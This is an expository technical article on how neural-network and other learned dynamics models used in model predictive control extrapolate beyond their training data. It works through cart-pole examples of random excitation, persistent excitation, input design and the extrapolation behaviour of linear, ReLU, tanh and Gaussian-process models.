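# How learned forward-dynamics models extrapolate beyond their training data in model predictive control

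## Learned forward models, model predictive control and the cart-pole

A forward dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the action applied to it. Engineers have long derived such models from the laws of motion, but a model can also be learned by driving the system, recording its motion, and fitting a flexible function, now often a neural network, to the data. A controller can then use the learned model as a simulator to try out sequences of actions before choosing one for the real machine.

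In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) recorded simulated walking and swimming robots taking purely random actions, trained networks on the recordings, and used the networks to produce usable gaits. They could set a new task by changing the scoring rule, without retraining. But a few randomly driven trajectories cover only a small part of what a system can do, and control that works well within that part often fails outside it.

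### States, actions and the one-step fit

The state of a system is a list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future motion. For a mechanical system, these are positions and velocities. The running example here is the cart-pole, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. Its four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is whatever the controller sets, in this case a horizontal force on the cart. A state and an action together form a point in the state-action space, which has five dimensions for the cart-pole.

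Time runs in short steps of, say, 0.02 seconds. To gather data, an experimenter applies a sequence of actions (the excitation) and records the state at every step. The recording then falls apart into many small examples, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Most current models learn the change of state instead of the next state itself, so that the prediction reads

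next state = state + f(state, action)

and the fit consists in choosing the weights w of the function f to minimise the average squared error over the N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ‖(sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ; w)‖²

Here sₜ and aₜ stand for the state and the action at step t. This is the one-step loss.

Nagabandi and colleagues train the network to predict the change in state because consecutive states are very similar. A network that had to output the whole next state could get nearly everything right by copying its input, and the effect of the physics would be only a tiny part of its output. For example, a pole at rest five degrees off upright, on a cart of ordinary laboratory size, rotates by less than a thousandth of a radian in 0.02 seconds. Nagabandi and colleagues add that a longer step puts more information into each example but makes the function harder to learn. Lutter, Hasenclever and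 colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, use a close variant, state + Δt · f(state, action), where Δt is the length of the step and f is therefore a rate of change. They credit the change-of-state form with more stable long-term predictions.

Units also affect the squared error. Lutter and colleagues note that velocities are usually about ten times larger than positions, so without scaling, it mostly measures error in velocity. The usual fix is to divide each variable by its spread in the data.

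Two features of this loss cause difficulty later. Each prediction starts from a measured state, never from an earlier prediction. The average also covers only the recorded examples, so the loss does not constrain f where there are no data. Practitioners normally check a fit by its error on held-out recordings, but these come from the same source as the training data, so a low held-out error is no evidence of accuracy in other regions.

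### Planning with the model

Model predictive control, or MPC, is the usual way to turn such a model into a controller. Chemical plants and oil refineries have run on it for decades, mostly with linear models. At every time step the controller goes through the same loop:

1. Measure the current state of the real system.
2. Take many candidate action sequences of a fixed length, the planning horizon, and simulate each one. The model predicts the state after the first action, then receives that prediction as its input for the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
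3. Score every simulated trajectory (a simulated rollout) with a cost function that encodes the task, and choose the sequence with the lowest total.
4. Execute the first action of that sequence on the real system and discard the others.
5. Return to step 1 with the newly measured state.

The cost function can be very simple. To get a cart-pole's pole upright in the middle of the track, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, used 0.1x² + 0.1x′² − cos θ + 0.02θ′², where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle from upright, and a prime marks a rate of change. This cost is lowest when the cart is centred, the pole is upright and both are still. Their planner used random shooting, drawing 1,000 random candidates at every time step, and ran in real time at 100 updates a second.

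Because each plan starts from a fresh measurement and the controller executes only the plan's first action, the loop corrects for part of the model's error. Later predictions, such as the tenth, still affect which first action looks best. The excitation produced the model's inputs during training, but the planner proposes them during control, and nothing in the five steps keeps those proposals close to the recorded data.

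### The cart-pole

The cart-pole suits the study of these problems because its true dynamics fit on one line. Let the cart have mass M, let the pole be a weightless rod of length l with a mass m at its end, and let F be the horizontal force on the cart. Measure the angle θ from the upright position, so that θ = 0 is the top and θ = π the bottom. Without friction, the angular acceleration of the pole is

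θ″ = [(M + m) g sin θ − cos θ (F + m l θ′² sin θ)] / [l (M + m sin² θ)]

where g is the acceleration of gravity. The formula combines two simpler statements. *Sample* derivations differ in their bookkeeping, but *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) writes the second of them in a form that is easy to read: θ″ = (g sin θ − x″ cos θ)/l. Gravity tips the pole over, and the acceleration x″ of the cart, which moves the hinge sideways, tips it the other way. The other statement is the balance of horizontal forces on the cart, which gives x″. Putting it into the first yields the full equation, and each of its parts then has a meaning of its own.

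- (M + m) g sin θ is gravity. Near the top it pushes the pole further from upright, and near the bottom it pulls the pole back towards hanging. The cart's mass appears in it because the cart is free to move: as the pole tips one way it shoves the cart the other way, and this speeds up the fall.
- −F cos θ is the controller's influence. It is strongest when the pole is vertical and vanishes when the pole is horizontal, since moving the hinge along the line of the rod cannot turn the rod. It also has opposite signs in the upper and lower half of the circle.
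- −m l θ′² sin θ cos θ comes from the pole's own rotation. A mass on a circular path pulls outward on its hinge, and the horizontal part of that pull acts on the cart just as an extra push would. It grows with the square of the speed, so it is negligible in gentle motion and large in a fast swing.
- l (M + m sin² θ) is the resistance to all of this. With the pole vertical, a push has only the cart to accelerate. With the pole horizontal it must drag the pole's mass along as well.

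Published versions of the formulas differ in ways that don't change the argument but can confuse anyone comparing them. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, measures the angle from the hanging position, as does *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026). A derivation in UC Santa Barbara's *Cart-pole system* (2010) counts a leftward tilt as positive, which flips the sign of the force term. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) has a factor of 4/3 in the denominator, which indicates a uniform rod instead of a point mass.

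The arithmetic below uses M = 1 kg, m = 0.1 kg, l = 0.5 m and a force of at most 10 newtons in either direction. These values are a common choice, and *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) and *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* both use them.

### Known equations and unknown ones

Control engineers use the term "system identification" for fitting a model of a dynamical system to measurements, and they date its beginnings to the late 1950s. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, describe three ingredients: the data, a set of candidate models, and a criterion, typically a sum of squared errors, for selecting one of them. Training a neural network on the one-step loss fits that description, with an exceptionally flexible set of candidates. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Model Identification and Learning*, likewise treat "system identification" and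 "model learning" as names that different subfields use for the same problem.

The classical version in robotics is narrower. The engineer knows the form of the equations and fits only the constants. For the cart-pole, that means writing down the formula above and estimating M, m and l. Sahoo and colleagues define system identification in this narrow sense to distinguish it from their own method, which has to find the formula as well as its constants. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) distinguishes black-box from grey-box models by their sources of information. A black-box model is built from the measured data alone, so the data must contain everything relevant about the system, whereas a grey-box model also draws on other knowledge.

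Suppose an experimenter gently rocks a hanging pole and measures how the cart and pole respond. If noise and friction are small, those measurements determine M, m and l, and the known formula then also predicts the motion near the top, where the pole never went. A black-box network fitted to the same recording has no such formula from which to predict that motion.

Knowing the form of the equations does not guarantee accurate extrapolation. Lee and colleagues point out that data from a robot holding static postures lack information about its inertia, however good the equations are. They also list effects that standard mechanical models describe badly, including complicated friction and actuator dynamics. An equation that omits a term is wrong even where a flexible model with enough data would be accurate.

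### Balancing and swing-up

Cart-pole control can mean either of two different tasks. In balancing, the pole starts near upright and the controller keeps it there. In swing-up, the pole starts hanging down, and the controller must swing it upright and hold it there.

Balancing needs very little of the equation. For small angles and speeds, sin θ is about θ, cos θ is about 1, and the rotation term drops out, which leaves

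θ″ ≈ [(M + m) g θ − F] / (M l)

or, with the numbers above, θ″ ≈ 21.6 θ − 2F. This is a linear relation with two constants. Balancing is a standard exercise in introductory control courses, Tedrake writes, because simple linear techniques suffice, while swing-up requires a full nonlinear treatment. The linear regime has its limits even so. For a pole momentarily at rest, the force that just cancels gravity is (M + m) g tan θ, and at a tilt of about 43 degrees this reaches the full 10 newtons. Beyond that angle the controller can no longer push a resting pole straight back up.

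No direct push can therefore raise a hanging pole upright, so the controller has to swing it up by adding energy. Raising the mass from bottom to top takes 2mgl, about one joule here. Åström and Furuta (1996) showed in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control* that if the hinge accelerates at u, the pole's energy changes at the rate −m l u θ′ cos θ. A push has no effect on this energy when the pole is still or horizontal, and has the most effect when the pole is moving fast through the vertical. The controller therefore has to reverse its push as the pole reverses, so that it adds energy on every swing.

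How many swings it takes depends on how hard the hinge can accelerate. Åström and Furuta found that a single swing is enough if the hinge can reach 4/3 of g. Two swings are enough down to about 0.58 g, and at a quarter of g the pole needs five. In the example a force of 10 newtons on a one-kilogram cart gives roughly 1 g, which means two swings, and a limit of 2.5 newtons would mean five. (Their analysis has the controller set the hinge's acceleration directly, which is nearly true when the pole is as light as this one.)

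A weakly driven pole therefore swings back and forth in widening arcs on both sides, so its controller has to handle the full circle of angles. Wider arcs also bring higher speeds. To coast from the bottom to the top while the cart moves at constant velocity, the pole must pass the bottom at 2√(g/l), almost 9 radians per second. At that speed, the squared-speed term that a balancing controller could ignore is large.

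### Coverage and extrapolation

Coverage is how much of the state-action space relevant to a task the training data contain, and how densely they sample it. A recording of small wobbles around upright may cover nearly all the states and actions needed for balancing but almost none of those needed for swing-up. Narrow starting points are still common. In the cart-pole data for *Bilinear Mamba-Koopman Neural MPC for Varying Dynamics* (2026), for example, every episode began with the pole at rest within 0.1 radian of the zero angle and then applied independent random forces.

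Extrapolation is prediction for state-action pairs outside the region the data cover. A model fitted to pushes of one newton extrapolates when the planner evaluates a push of ten newtons, even if the pole hangs exactly where it did during the recording. The region has no sharp edge, because a trajectory is a curve through the five-dimensional space of states and actions, and how close a point must lie to the curve to count as covered is a matter of judgement.

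Schoukens and Ljung explain that a linear model is a flat plane, which a few points determine everywhere, while a nonlinear model is a curved surface, and samples from one region do not determine its shape elsewhere. They advise avoiding extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight supplies the shape. A controller that learns from a randomly pushed, hanging pole and then attempts a swing-up goes against this advice, because it has no data near the upright goal. Its success depends on how accurately a model fitted near the bottom predicts the pole's motion near the top.

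## Which states and actions random excitation records

The simplest way to excite a hanging pole is to apply a new random force at every time step, with left and right equally likely. A long enough recording will cover the full range of forces the motor can produce, but less of the range of possible states, because each state depends on all the earlier pushes, and independent random pushes mostly cancel out.

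### Why random pushes cancel

Dividing each force by its limit gives an action between −1 and 1. If 50 actions are drawn independently and uniformly from that range, each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. Variances of independent numbers add, so the sum of the 50 has variance 50/3 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. A steady push at half strength has a sum of 25, about six standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one random sequence in a billion has a sum that large. The mismatch grows with more steps, because the steady sum grows in proportion to the number of steps and the typical random sum only with its square root. At 200 steps, the steady push is about twelve standard deviations above the mean.

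For the cart-pole with a 10-newton force limit, a steady 5 newtons applied for one second (50 steps of 0.02 seconds) leaves the cart and pole moving at about 4.5 metres per second. A typical random sequence of forces over the same second leaves them at about 0.7 metres per second.

*Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which random pushes cancel each other and the recording misses part of the system. Each step halves the state vector and adds a push of length at most 1. Once the vector is longer than 1.5, a different and unknown rule applies. Pushes in the same direction exceed that length in three steps. Random pushes exceed it only if consecutive ones happen to line up, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

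### The hanging pole

Swing-up requires pushes timed to the swing, but a random push is as likely to slow the pole as to speed it up. The swing still builds up a little because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a push that speeds up the pole adds slightly more energy than an equal push that slows it removes. The average energy gain near the bottom of the swing is about 0.0007 joules per step.

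After two seconds the pole has about 0.07 joules of energy, or 7% of what it needs to reach the top, enough to swing about 30 degrees to either side. At that rate a frictionless pole would need roughly half a minute to gain the full amount, or about eight minutes if the force limit were 2.5 newtons. Runs rarely last that long, because the cart's random drift typically carries it more than a metre from its starting point within two seconds, which ends the run on a short laboratory track.

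Random data from a hanging start therefore cluster near the bottom. Within 30 degrees of it, cos θ stays between −1 and −0.87, so a push has nearly the same effect on the pole throughout the recording, and the data contain no examples of this effect changing sign at the horizontal. The pole passes the bottom at about 2.3 radians per second but needs nearly 9 to coast to the top, so the squared-speed term is about fifteen times smaller than at that speed. Sahoo and colleagues, whose results come later, trained their cart-pole models on random rollouts.

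### Persistent excitation in linear systems

For linear systems, control theory has an exact condition for when a recording suffices. Suppose the next state is A·x + B·u plus noise, where x is the state, u the action, and A and B are unknown matrices. Stack each state and action into one vector z = (x, u). The data are persistently exciting if

Σ zₜ zₜᵀ ⪰ c·I for some c > 0

where I is the identity matrix. In words, take any direction of unit length in the state-action space, measure how far each recorded pair extends along it, and add up the squares. The total must be at least c in every direction. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, give this condition, as an average over the noise, for the case in which A and B could be anything. Without noise it reduces to a yes-or-no test. *BLISS* (2026) gives it as necessary and sufficient for recovering A and B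 that the matrix with one recorded state-action pair per row has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others.

Without random excitation, a model can fit its training data perfectly and still mispredict the effect of other actions. Suppose the next state is a·x + b·u, with true values a = 1 and b = 0.5, and a feedback controller sets u = −x during the whole recording. The state then halves at every step, so the recording fixes only the difference a − b. The true pair fits the data perfectly, but so do a = 0.5, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 1.5. All three models predict further recordings of the same kind without error, but at x = 1 with u = +1 they predict next states of 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5, respectively.

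Every recorded pair in this example lies on the line u = −x, so the sum of squares along the direction (1, 1) is zero, however much data of this kind is collected. Adding random variation to u that is 1% as large as the state makes the sum nonzero and the parameters identifiable in principle. But the data then extend 200 times further along (1, −1) than along (1, 1), so the estimate along (1, 1) is 200 times less precise. The matrix must therefore be well conditioned, with no direction much weaker than the rest.

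When the dynamics are linear, a model fitted in one region of the state space holds everywhere, so the data must be varied but can come from any region if the noise is small. *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions* (Lekang and Lamperski, 2022) recalls the classic result that an input with enough different frequencies excites the state, and independent random actions contain all frequencies.

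Random actions can be the best choice. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues study a learner deciding between two candidate systems that differ in a single entry of A. In their first case, Gaussian noise has the same lower bound on the number of samples as the best possible input. They then add d inputs that drive only parts of the system that the learner already knows. Noise spreads its power over all d + 1 inputs, so only a fraction 1/(d + 1) of it helps distinguish the two systems, and its bound becomes much larger than that of a designed input.

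### Why nonlinear systems also need the right places

The same algebra applies to many nonlinear systems if fixed functions of state and action, called features, replace z. The next state is then an unknown matrix times the feature vector, and the sum of outer products runs over feature vectors. Unlike an entry of z, a feature can be zero or constant over a whole region. If the trajectory never leaves that region, varying the input more does not help.

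Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, construct a one-dimensional example. The next state is a·f(x − 4) + b·u + w, where f is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. The action u is uniform on [−2, 2] and the noise w is uniform on [−1, 1]. Starting from zero, the state can never exceed 3, so f(x − 4) is always zero. In their simulation, the error in the estimate of b shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer, while the error in the estimate of a stays at its initial value.

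Neural networks have the same problem in their individual units. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary in state space and rises linearly on the other. A recording that stays on the zero side contains no information about that unit's output weight. Lekang and Lamperski prove that a trajectory excites a layer of such units if it crosses every unit's boundary in every time window of some fixed length and meets two more technical requirements. For networks of radial-basis units, each of which responds only near its own centre, *Kernel Center Adaptation in the Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Embedding Method* (2020) gives a matching condition, that the trajectory keeps returning to the neighbourhood of every centre. According to *Extended Deterministic Learning under Local Finite-Time Excitation* (2026), when a recording does not meet this condition, only the units near the path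 respond appreciably, and the fitted model is accurate along the path.

Musavi and colleagues prove, however, that independent random actions are sufficient if the features are known and real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents them around every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are real-analytic. The values of such a function on any small interval determine it everywhere, so it cannot be constant in one region and vary in another. If the system is stable and the noise is bounded and of a suitable kind, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the recording. A pendulum with unknown mass and length meets the conditions, and so does a drone. The result formalizes the example of the gently rocked pole, whose known equation also holds at the top.

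However, the theorem requires the right features in advance, and a network that learns its own features has no such list. The theorem also doesn't give the size of its constants, which can be very unfavorable. Suppose the candidate features include both the pole's angle from hanging and the sine of that angle. At 0.1 radian the two differ by less than 0.0002, so distinguishing them takes a very long or very clean recording. Even at 30 degrees they differ by just 5%. At the top, the sine is 0 and the angle is 3.14, so a model that has learned the angle instead of the sine predicts a large restoring force where there is none. The recording near the bottom is persistently exciting in the strict sense but still nearly useless for predicting what happens at the top.

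### Signals that reach further

The easiest remedy is to hold each action for longer. Drawing five random actions instead of 50 and holding each for ten steps raises the standard deviation of the sum of the 50 pushes to 12.9. About one sequence in forty then reaches a sum of 25, which was practically impossible with 50 separate draws.

Engineers describe random excitation signals by their spectrum, which is how their power is divided between slow and fast variation. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) defines a family of noise whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. White noise has β = 0 and no correlation from one step to the next, pink noise has β = 1, and red noise has β = 2. With a lower β, a random walk driven by the noise changes direction more often and stays closer to its starting point.

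The pole responds mainly to excitation near its own swing frequency, about 0.74 swings per second for small swings. White noise updated 50 times a second has nearly all its power at higher frequencies. Holding each action for ten steps raises the power near the swing frequency about ninefold, and the pole gains energy about nine times as fast, but the cart also drifts further. A sine wave at the swing frequency avoids most of the drift, but wider swings take longer, so a sine of fixed frequency soon falls out of step with the pole. Sums of several sines, or a sine whose frequency sweeps through a range, cover more frequencies.

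Published comparisons also find that smooth random actions explore the state space better than independent ones, though few measure the difference. Farid and Sakr (2021), in *Few-Shot System Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, generated 100,000 episodes of 500 steps for simulated pendulum and cart-pole systems, using both independent random actions and Perlin noise, a smooth random signal. They report that Perlin noise explored the state space better but don't quantify the improvement.

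Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, in *A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models*, used two kinds of smooth excitation on a real three-joint arm. One drew each torque sequence from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth random curves, with a length scale (roughly the time over which a torque stays similar) between 0.016 and 0.255 seconds. The other had the arm track sums of three sines. Smooth excitation does not by itself give enough coverage. When they trained models on slow sines in the left part of the arm's range, every method made substantially larger errors on recordings with faster sines or the full range. Exploring widely also required a safety override that replaced the commanded torques whenever they would have driven the arm into itself or its joint limits.

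Releasing the pole from many angles and speeds gets around the cancellation problem, because it records the upper half of the circle even if the actions never swing the pole there. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware a person or a device must put the pole in place. The data also include few samples near upright, where the system is unstable. A pole released three degrees from upright falls past the horizontal in about a second, so most of a longer recording again shows the pole swinging below it.

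### Designed inputs

Input design replaces the fixed random signal with one that an algorithm chooses to make the data informative. For linear systems, the traditional aim is to reduce the effect of noise on the estimated parameters. In recent work on flexible nonlinear models, the aim is instead to spread the data across the state space.

Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, trained a program by trial and error to choose inputs. They divided a region of the state space into a 30 × 30 grid and rewarded the program for each new cell the system entered, with a smaller bonus for cells it had rarely visited. They compared the program's signal with a swept sine and two sums of 59 sines, one with phases chosen to keep the peaks low and the other with phases chosen to spread out the states the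 system visits. All four signals had the same amplitude limit and lasted 20 seconds. The test systems were a mass on a nonlinear spring and the Van der Pol oscillator, which has nonlinear damping.

| Input signal | Spring: area covered | Spring: unevenness | Van der Pol: area covered | Van der Pol: unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sines, low peaks | 18.79% | 1.09 | 36.93% | 1.77 |
| Swept sine | 44.97% | 1.44 | 30.55% | 1.43 |
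| Sum of sines, spread states | 47.34% | 1.99 | 35.75% | 1.75 |
| Learned input | 71.72% | 0.52 | 30.46% | 1.28 |

Area is the size of the smallest convex shape containing all visited states, as a share of the chosen region, so holes inside the shape count as covered. Unevenness measures how much the empty space around each sample varies, and lower is better. On the spring, the learned input does clearly better than the other inputs on both measures, although it leaves one large hole in the middle. On the Van der Pol oscillator, it covers slightly less area than the others, but more evenly.

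For the spring, it learned a signal that oscillates at about 2 hertz, the system's resonant frequency at that force. The signal's amplitude rises and falls, so the mass moves both gently and violently.

Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compared their method with signals fixed in advance, including white and pink noise. Their simulated system has two valleys separated by a barrier, and weak forcing leaves it in one valley for long periods. Their method is a form of MPC that scores each candidate sequence by how much it should reduce the model's uncertainty over a chosen region of states and actions. With 250 samples per experiment and equal input power, this method left the model with much less uncertainty than white noise did. Pink noise came closest to the method's result among the fixed signals,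 because its long pushes in one direction carried the system over the barrier. The error of the fitted dynamics followed the same pattern.

Choosing inputs that lead to unvisited states requires a model of how the system gets there, which is what the data are meant to provide. Witmeur and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their program the exact equations, and they have yet to fit models to the resulting data. Mania and colleagues assume an initial recording that is already informative, then repeatedly plan a path to a poorly known region, try to follow it and refit the model. *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (2025) starts with a batch of passively chosen inputs, for instance random ones, and chooses each later input with the model fitted so far. Designed experiments therefore tend to begin with random inputs, and their first plans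 rely on a model fitted to little else. Comparisons of random, expert and curiosity-driven data address more directly whether the wider data improve control.

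## What fitted models predict outside their training data

The one-step loss constrains a model only at the recorded states and actions, so many functions fit a recording equally well and disagree elsewhere. The dynamics outside the data are non-identifiable, meaning the data cannot determine them. The fitted model still makes predictions there, but they depend on the class of functions the engineer chose and on how training picks one function from that class.

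### Many functions fit the same recording

The arithmetic below keeps M = 1 kg and m = 0.1 kg but uses a longer rod, l = 1 m, with g = 9.81 m/s². Let φ be the pole's angle from hanging, so that φ = 0 is the bottom and φ = π the top. The equation of motion becomes

φ″ = [cos φ (F − m l φ′² sin φ) − (M + m) g sin φ] / [l (M + m sin² φ)]

For a pole at rest with no force on the cart, the angular acceleration is −10.8 sin φ, which the denominator reduces by at most 9%. In small swings, the straight line φ is close to sin φ. The cubic φ − φ³/6, the first two terms of the sine's power series, is closer still, with an error below 0.1% up to 30 degrees. At the top, the sine gives no acceleration, the line gives 34 rad/s² back towards the bottom, and the cubic gives 22 rad/s² onward past the top.

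In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how well data can separate such candidates. Suppose two functions differ by ε (root mean square) over the training region, and the recording holds N samples with random noise of standard deviation σ. No procedure for choosing between them, held-out error included, can guarantee the right choice with a probability above

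Φ(√N ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When ε is tiny compared with σ/√N, this is barely better than a coin toss.

Suppose noise makes each measured acceleration wrong by about 0.5 rad/s², which is the effect of a velocity error of 0.01 rad/s over a 0.02-second step. If the samples spread evenly over 30 degrees on either side of the bottom, about 300 of them, or six seconds of recording, give a 95% chance of telling the line from the sine. Telling the cubic from the sine takes about 2.4 million samples, or 13 hours. If the swings stay within 0.1 radian, telling even the line from the sine takes nearly 6 million. The gap between the line and the sine grows with the cube of the angle, so doubling the range of the swings helps as much as recording for 64 times as long.

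Those figures are for a choice between two known formulas. A flexible network can also represent infinitely many functions that match the sine to any tolerance over the recorded range and behave in any way outside it.

An ordinary held-out set can therefore mislead, but one taken from just outside the training range can help. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials in which the true function was a sine and the candidates were a model with periodic inputs, two polynomials and a plain network. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out parts of the training range, picked the periodic model 81% of the time and a polynomial in the remaining 56 trials. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside that range picked the periodic model every time. For the pole, that would mean training on angles up to 25 degrees and testing on angles between 25 and 30. The method can only rank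 the candidates it is given, though, and they may all be wrong.

### A linear fit at the bottom

The simplest model to follow through is a linear one. Near the bottom, the equation of motion reduces to

φ″ ≈ −10.79 φ + F

and a linear model fitted to small swings recovers these two constants. It then applies them at every angle. In the table, a negative acceleration points back towards the bottom.

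| Angle from hanging | True acceleration at rest, no force (rad/s²) | Linear model | True effect of 1 newton (rad/s²) | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | −1.87 | −1.88 | +0.98 | +1 |
| 30° | −5.26 | −5.65 | +0.84 | +1 |
| 60° | −8.69 | −11.30 | +0.47 | +1 |
| 90° | −9.81 | −16.95 | 0 | +1 |
| 135° | −7.27 | −25.43 | −0.67 | +1 |
| 180° | 0 | −33.90 | −1 | +1 |

(A least-squares line through data covering 30 degrees on either side would be about 4% flatter, which lowers the 34 at the top to about 32.)

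In the linear model, the force pulling the pole back to the bottom keeps growing all the way to the top, like a spring's, although the top is actually an unstable equilibrium. Holding the pole upright against that force would take 34 newtons, more than three times the 10-newton limit, so balancing looks impossible in this model.

The last two columns show an error that does more harm to a controller. A push has opposite effects on a hanging and an upright pole, because the equation of motion multiplies the force by cos φ, as do the cart-pole equations in *Meta-iLaD* (2026). If the cart jerks to the right, the mass at the end of the rod lags to the left. On a clock face, a hanging pole then moves from 6 towards 9, which is clockwise, while an upright pole moves from 12 towards 9, which is counterclockwise.

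When the pole is at rest 5 degrees short of upright (φ = 175°), a push of −10 newtons accelerates it upward at 9.0 rad/s², and a push of +10 newtons accelerates it downward at 10.9 rad/s². In the linear model, a positive push always raises φ, so a controller using that model to raise the pole applies +10 newtons and drives it back down. The model makes the same sign error in every state above the horizontal, so pushes timed to add energy to the swing remove it instead.

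Fitting more small swings does not cure this, since a push has nearly the same effect throughout such a recording.

### Networks with ReLU units

A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. Training bends it to follow the target where there is data, but the loss does not reward further bends outside that region. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a very wide two-layer ReLU network, trained by gradient descent on squared error, approaches a linear function along every ray from the origin. The deviation from that line shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. In the paper's experiments, which varied depth, width, learning rate and batch size, predictions became linear almost as soon as the ray left the data, and straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99.

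As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only when the training data surrounded the origin in all directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in the training data, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors on linear functions grew much larger outside the data. A recording in which the force always opposes the motion also fails to surround the origin in all directions.

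For the pole, a ReLU network that fits the data well up to 30 degrees and then continues the slope at that edge predicts about −28 rad/s² at the top. This is slightly closer to the true value of zero than the linear fit's −34, but still far from it. The predicted effect of a push doesn't reverse sign either. The effect of one newton is constant within a linear piece, so a network that forms no new pieces beyond the data keeps it at roughly +0.84 all the way up.

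*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which of the representable functions is the true one. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the kink in |x| meets both conditions and extrapolates almost perfectly. One trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth meets only the first. A ReLU network fails the first condition on the cart-pole, because the dynamics contain sines, cosines and products, which are not piecewise linear.

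Networks with smoother units than ReLU can also extrapolate linearly in both directions. GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, goes flat on one side and grows linearly on the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x² between −3 and 3 and found linear growth on both sides. Of its 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so each side had its own set of growing units. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 further networks of various widths, 14 also grew linearly on both sides.

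### Networks that level off

Tanh and sigmoid units have bounded outputs, so networks built from them do too. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that the output of a tanh network of any depth tends to a constant along every ray, and that the constant depends on the ray's direction. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) add that networks with one input approach the constant exponentially fast.

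The network need not flatten at the last value in the data. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network, trained on the same parabola, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training value was 9. The error can be large even on a smooth, slow process. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports on networks trained on two years of ground settlement, all with training errors of 2 to 3 millimetres. By year ten, the tanh and sigmoid networks underestimated the settlement by 39%, because their predictions had nearly stopped changing while the ground was still sinking. The ReLU network's prediction kept growing in a straight line.

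A tanh model of the pole that flattened right at 30 degrees would predict an angular acceleration of about −5 rad/s² at the top, and one that flattened later would predict a larger magnitude. Once all of a model's units have saturated, the force has no effect on its prediction. This is less harmful than an effect with the wrong sign, but a controller cannot balance the pole with such a model.

Layer normalization, a common component of modern networks, has a similar consequence. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, which removes most of the information about how large the input was. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer anywhere in a very wide ReLU network keeps its average prediction bounded for every input, however far away. In their tests on one-dimensional functions, plain ReLU networks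 continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with a normalization layer quickly flattened out. The guarantee depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weight settings fit the data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalization layer, but gradient descent from a random start does not reach them.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new point with the training points. Let Z be the recorded state-action pairs, Y the recorded outputs and z* the new pair. As Gandhi, Pan and Theodorou (2018) set it out in *Pseudospectral Model Predictive Control under Partially Learned Dynamics*, the mean prediction is

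K(z*, Z) [K(Z, Z) + σ²I]⁻¹ Y

where K measures the similarity between pairs and σ² is the noise variance. With the usual squared-exponential kernel, the similarity between two points a distance d apart falls off as exp(−d²/2λ²), where λ is a length scale fitted to the data. Far from the data, every entry of K(z*, Z) is nearly zero, and so is the prediction. From the edge of a 30-degree recording to the top is 2.6 radians. With λ = 0.5, the similarity there is about one in a million, and with λ = 1 it is about 3%.

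At the top, zero is the correct acceleration for a resting pole with no force applied. But the model also predicts zero acceleration at 135 degrees, where a real pole would fall, and predicts that pushing has no effect. If Gaussian processes predict the changes in all four state variables, every predicted change is zero, so a simulated pole that enters this region stops immediately, even if it was moving fast.

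Gandhi and colleagues keep the predicted state from freezing by fitting the Gaussian process to the errors of a physics model. Far from the data, the learned correction fades and only the physics model's prediction remains. The physics model is a much better fallback if its equations are roughly right. A Gaussian process also returns a variance that rises away from the data, which a planner can use as a warning.

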